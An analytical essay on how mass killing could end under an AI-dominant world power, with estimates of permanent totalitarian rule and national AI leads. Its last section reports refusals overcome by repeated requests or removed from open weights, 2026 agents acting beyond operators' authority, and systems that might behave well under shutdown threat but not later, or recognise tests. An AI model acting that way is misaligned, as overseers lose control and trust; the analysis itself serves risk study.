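An AI-dominant power could still fall if a collapse disabled its machines. If the ruler let chip factories or power grids decay until his forces stopped working, regions might break away and become rivals. A collapse that severe would probably kill a great many people, and a ruler with competent AI systems would have strong reasons to protect their supply of chips and electricity.

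### Killing that ends as planned

Sixteen of the 43 mass killings that Conley and Hazlett studied ended because the perpetrators had achieved their goals. A ruler with no rival can also achieve his goals, and the effect on the victims depends on what those goals are.

If a ruler kills to crush a rebellion, most of the group he associates with it may survive, as most Igbo did after Nigeria defeated Biafra. When rulers in the past wanted to remove a people from its land, the killing could stop once the survivors had fled abroad. Under a single world power, survivors would have nowhere to flee, and the ruler might kill them instead. If he aims to exterminate a group, the killing ends as planned when nobody in the group is left.

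Some kinds of killing have no natural end. Stalin's mass operations could have continued almost indefinitely because each interrogation produced new suspects. A ruler who is cruel because he enjoys it lacks even a stated goal. He wants the suffering itself, so he has a reason to keep his victims alive and to replace those who die. He would stop only if he lost interest, changed his mind, or lost power.

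MacAskill thinks this possibility deserves serious attention. People who seek power are more likely than others to have the "dark tetrad" traits of sadism, narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. He therefore thinks a global dictator would be more likely than an average person to do something like torture enemies for entertainment.

The inference may be weaker for someone who took power through AI. Past dictators rose by intimidating and outmanoeuvring other people, while an engineer or executive might succeed through technical foresight. But he would still have to want to rule everyone, and once in power he would have even less need than earlier dictators to hide his character.

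### Changes of strategy

Even without a rival, perpetrators could also make a strategic shift, in which they give up mass killing but keep power, though foreign governments could no longer press them to do so.

AI might let a ruler get what he wants with less killing, because a government that can follow everyone's movements and conversations has less reason to kill people it merely suspects. Its subjects would live under permanent surveillance, and the ruler could start killing again whenever he chose. Stalin's subjects lived under a similar threat after 1938.

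The same technology would make killing less damaging to the regime that does it. Stalin's Terror removed managers and officers whom the country needed, which may have helped persuade him to end it. If machines did those jobs, killing the people who once held them would do the state little harm. Perpetrators have often changed course when killing hurt their own interests too much, and under an AI-dominant power this might happen less often. An end to the killing would then depend more on a change of heart, because rulers would have fewer practical reasons to stop.

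### MacAskill's case for permanent rule

*Persistent Path-Dependence* answers the objection that nothing people do now will matter in the very long run, because history keeps changing. MacAskill replies that history has kept changing for reasons that AI could remove, and he gives largely the same reasons as Finnveden and colleagues. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always ends up in one slot.

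He goes further than they do on revolt. He thinks a future dictator would be more likely to rule a population designed to support him than one that secretly hated him, which is what people usually imagine. Most beings in such a world would probably be AI systems, whose makers could choose their preferences, and it might become possible to choose the preferences of human children too. A dictator who knew his subjects would never rebel would not need to spy on them.

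MacAskill also imagines that Stalin could have copied his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsider interfered. Finnveden and colleagues warn, however, that copies of a ruler might quarrel.

Future technology might even let people make their own beliefs permanent, so a fanatic could remove his own ability to doubt his cause. If a ruler did this, he could no longer change his mind and stop the killing, which would otherwise be one of the few ways left for it to end.

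A ruler would not need all of these technologies at the start. A government might first secure its power for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls from one stage to the next. If the risk stays at 5 per cent per stage, a regime has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten stages, or 10,230 years. If the risk starts at 5 per cent and halves at every stage, the chance of surviving for ever is about 90 per cent.

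MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen. He accepts that even a world dictatorship would not settle the future completely, because the dictator might later give up power or think carefully about his values. But he thinks a dictator who never has to defend his views in open debate is less likely to reflect on them. He is also concerned with how long values last, and a regime might keep its values forever but finish its killing early on.

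### Objections to permanent rule

80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism*, a version of Clare's overview, gives a would-be permanent dictator only about a 5 per cent chance of success, even if technology made permanent rule possible. He would have to solve hard technical problems, overcome fierce resistance and anticipate countless social changes. 80,000 Hours says this estimate is very uncertain. It is also low partly because other countries would try to stop him, but an AI-dominant power would already have overcome them.

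A more general objection is that large states can never fully control the people who run them. A ruler has to delegate to subordinates who have their own goals, and fear makes them obedient only while he can watch them. As circumstances change, some of them gain skills or information that he lacks. On this view, coups and rebellions are a normal result of ruling a complicated country.

A ruler who could not control his AI would still face this difficulty, and a system more capable than he is may be harder to supervise than a general. But a ruler can inspect and test an AI system far more thoroughly than a general, and he can restore an earlier version if it changes. The objection is strong for a ruler who relies on systems he does not understand, though he might then lose power to those systems rather than to the people he oppresses.

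The high number of past coups adds little to this objection, since few of them removed rulers as secure as Stalin or Mao.

A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, asks what would happen if several undying powers had conflicting values. They might fight until one destroyed the others, or compete forever. The same could happen inside an AI-dominant power if, for example, ten people shared control and each commanded separate AI forces. Any of them could protect the others' opponents or start a war, so they would be rivals to one another even though the group had no outside rival. Killing might then end much as it has in the past, but wars between them could also cause more of it.

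All of these would be most likely in the early years, when human engineers still maintained the systems, some workers could still strike, and the ruler had not yet arranged his succession. The table assumes that those years are over and that one person controls AI systems that work as he intends.

| Ending | What it depended on | Does that condition survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign defeat | A state or army outside the regime's control that could beat it | No |
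| Ruler's death | A mortal ruler, and successors who could take over his forces and change his policy | Only if he can still die and has not left an AI system or a like-minded heir to continue the policy |
| Coup | Insiders who could refuse orders or turn armed forces against him | Barely: only for the few people, if any, who can still change whom the AI systems obey |
| Internal revolt | The state's need for workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and often a refuge abroad | Almost certainly not |
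| Self-inflicted collapse | A disastrous decision, and usually an enemy able to exploit it | Only if the damage stops the ruler's machines from working |
| Ending as planned | A goal that killing can complete | Yes, but cruelty for its own sake has no such goal, and completing an extermination leaves no survivors |
| Strategic shift | The perpetrators' decision that killing no longer serves them, often under foreign pressure | Yes, but without foreign pressure and with fewer practical reasons to stop |

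## How likely such a power is: estimates and present AI systems

An AI-dominant power would need a lead that nobody could close and AI systems that did what its ruler wanted. No government or company has such a lead today. A few writers have tried to estimate the chance that a totalitarian state will gain such a lead and keep it permanently.

### Estimates of permanent totalitarian rule

Clare's first published estimate was about 1 in 30,000. He multiplied three guesses: a 10 per cent chance that someone invents an AI system that gives its owner a decisive edge, a 3 per cent chance that the first state to have it is totalitarian or becomes so, and a 1 per cent chance that this state makes its rule permanent.

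In *David Althaus's Shortform*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Althaus gave a much higher figure for a different outcome. He put the chance at "perhaps even more than 1%" that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would control a significant part of humanity's future and cause enormous suffering indefinitely. He agreed that such a regime was very unlikely to control all or most of that future. The regime he had in mind would therefore still have rivals, but he doubted that they would act against it. Clare expected other countries to resist a totalitarian superpower, whereas Althaus pointed out that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the Second World War.

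One reader who replied to Althaus called the estimate of 1 in 30,000 far too low. They asked what justified the final 1 per cent, and whether a dominant totalitarian state might start out as a democracy or a company. Clare's 3 per cent already allows for a free state that later turns totalitarian, but not for a company that takes power itself.

The final factor is the easiest to dispute. If the arguments for lock-in are right, a state that already dominated the world through AI would be safe from most of what ended earlier regimes, so its chance of lasting would be far above 1 per cent.

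Clare's article later changed all three guesses. 80,000 Hours now gives a 25 per cent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible within about a century, a 25 per cent chance that someone tries to use it that way, and a 5 per cent chance that they gain a decisive advantage and succeed. The product is about 0.3 per cent, roughly a hundred times the original estimate. The table shows how each version's product changes if only the last factor changes.

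| Last factor | Original version (10% × 3% × last factor) | Later version (25% × 25% × last factor) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 5% | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 320 |
| 25% | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 64 |
| 50% | 1 in 670 | 1 in 32 |

A regime can kill millions of people without being permanent. The Khmer Rouge held power for less than four years. An estimate concerned with mass killing under an AI-dominant power can therefore leave out permanence, the last factor in Clare's original calculation. Without it, the calculation gives a 0.3 per cent chance that such a totalitarian power arises at all.

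Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. His estimate depended heavily on whether rival states survived. He lowered it to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall and raised it to 25 per cent if that number fell to one, a 250-fold difference.

All of these numbers are guesses, with no record of past cases to check them against. They are most useful for showing which assumptions people disagree about.

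### How far ahead the leaders are

Measurements of present AI systems can at least show whether any developer is getting further ahead of the others. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of more than 50 tests into an index of AI capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. By June 2026, another 17 models had taken the lead, typically for about seven weeks each.

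This count exaggerates how often the lead passes to a competitor, because it includes times when a company overtook its own model. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 led one after the other for a total of 194 days. Some of the changes also reflect differences too small to be statistically meaningful.

The lead in AI has moved between companies much more than between countries. Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. In late 2026, *China's AI runs on American chips* from 80,000 Hours put the gap at six and a half months. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

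Other comparisons make the race look closer. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a difference of only 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, almost matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost. But a small difference in test scores can take months to close, and results vary by subject. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks.

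A company or country that cannot build a leading model can use an *open-weight* one, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI, or six months under a stricter definition of catching up. The gap averaged three months between 2023 and October 2025. The true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies sometimes keep their most capable models to themselves.

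*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, found the opposite trend for cyber-attacks. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. The institute warns against applying these results to other abilities, or assuming that open-weight models will soon match the large advances that two closed models made in April 2026.

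By these measures, no country or company is near a lead that others could not overcome. But a lead depends on computing power as well as model quality. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. Even with an equally good model, China could run far fewer copies of it than the United States could.

A lead of a few months would also matter more if progress sped up. Suppose AI systems took over AI research and made it ten times faster. A country that reached this point seven months before its nearest rival would make almost six years of progress, at today's pace, before the rival could speed up. Current measurements cannot show whether research will accelerate that much, or for how long.

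### Could one country outgrow all the others?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, describes how a lead in AI could become an overwhelming economic lead without conquest. With AGI and capable robots, a country could quickly turn extra output into extra workers, which it cannot do today. Those workers would produce still more output, so growth would speed up as the economy got bigger.

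Davidson illustrates this with the equation *Y(t)* = *Y₀* / (1 − *kY₀t*), where *Y₀* is the economy's starting output, *t* is time and *k* sets the pace. Under this equation, an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Suppose two economies start with 60 and 40 per cent of world output and do not trade. The larger has 67 per cent of the total once it has doubled, 86 per cent once it has grown tenfold and 98 per cent once it has grown a hundredfold. If both had grown at the same constant rate, their shares would not have changed.

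The equation eventually predicts infinite output, so it can describe only a limited period. Davidson also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, because smaller economies can combine and grow as one. A country would therefore need more than half of world output to be sure of doing so. The United States has about a quarter, but Davidson thinks its lead in AI could raise that share above half, and notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

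Davidson takes most seriously the objection that other countries can copy a leader's inventions for much less than it cost to make them. American AI companies would also have strong reasons to sell their services abroad. An AI system might, for example, show German workers how to build advanced robots in existing German factories, and those robots would be in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power might make that effort. He thinks the United States and its allies are more likely to make it together, by extending their controls on chip exports to authoritarian countries.

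A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that secrets would be much easier to keep once AI systems did the research, because no human researchers would be left to leak them. On this view, even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

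That condition matters because Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his argument. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) suggest in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* that other states could threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, until the leader shared its AI. They would have to make these threats while they were still strong enough to carry them out.

If the leader got through that period, it might make its advantage permanent by claiming the Sun's energy in space. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest could stay ahead even after others had copied all its technology.

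Davidson thinks a single company is less likely to outgrow the world, though he does not rule it out. In his example, a company has the only advanced AI and $1 trillion worth of factories and machines, which would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's roughly $400 trillion in nine months. He had estimated a doubling time of about a year immediately after AGI, but later came to think much faster growth was more plausible. The company's own government would also have strong reasons to intervene.

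Some current policy aims to widen democracies' lead over autocracies in AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow AI development safely only if they stay ahead, and should therefore keep their lead "as large as possible". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. A larger lead would make a dominant autocracy less likely, but it would also bring the leading democracies closer to dominance, and much would then depend on whether they stayed democratic.

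MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a project run by several democracies for this reason. They assume, for illustration, that each country's leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting autocratic control. If four such leaders would all have to agree, the chance falls to 0.16 per cent. That figure depends on the four leaders' aims being independent, but leaders can influence one another, and the same political movement can win power in several countries.

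### Would the AI obey?

A ruler could use a lead in AI against everyone else only if the AI obeyed him. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that the builders of the first AGI would have to choose what rules it followed. The obvious choice would be to let the project's governing board settle unclear cases and change the rules. If the builders could make the AI follow its rules, the board would control it and any later systems it built. At a private company, the chief executive could end up with that control. A very small group might therefore control the AI even if nobody had planned a takeover.

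Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI reports that anyone who has the model's weights can often reverse this training easily. In AISI's cyber tests, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but testers overcame this by repeating the request a few times. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without any resistance. These tests were about hacking, so they do not show how a model would respond to an order to kill civilians or help someone seize a country. They do suggest that built-in refusals are unlikely to be a lasting obstacle for a government that possesses the model.

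A model that never refuses would not be enough for a dictator, because it would help an engineer plotting against him just as readily. He would need a system that obeyed only him and could tell his orders from other people's, even when someone was trying to deceive it.

AI systems are also hard to control reliably. In 2026, AI agents acted outside their operators' authority, and El Financiero reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI backed some form of slowdown after a series of disturbing incidents. A ruler who gave such systems command of his weapons would be taking a serious risk.

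These failures may be weak evidence about far more capable systems. Better training might make those systems dependable. They might also behave well while people could still shut them down, but differently once they commanded an army. Testers can simulate that situation, but a capable system might recognise the simulation.

Obedience would be harder to secure for a state still trying to get ahead than for one that already dominated the world. It would have to trust new AI systems quickly, because every month of testing would give its rivals time to catch up.
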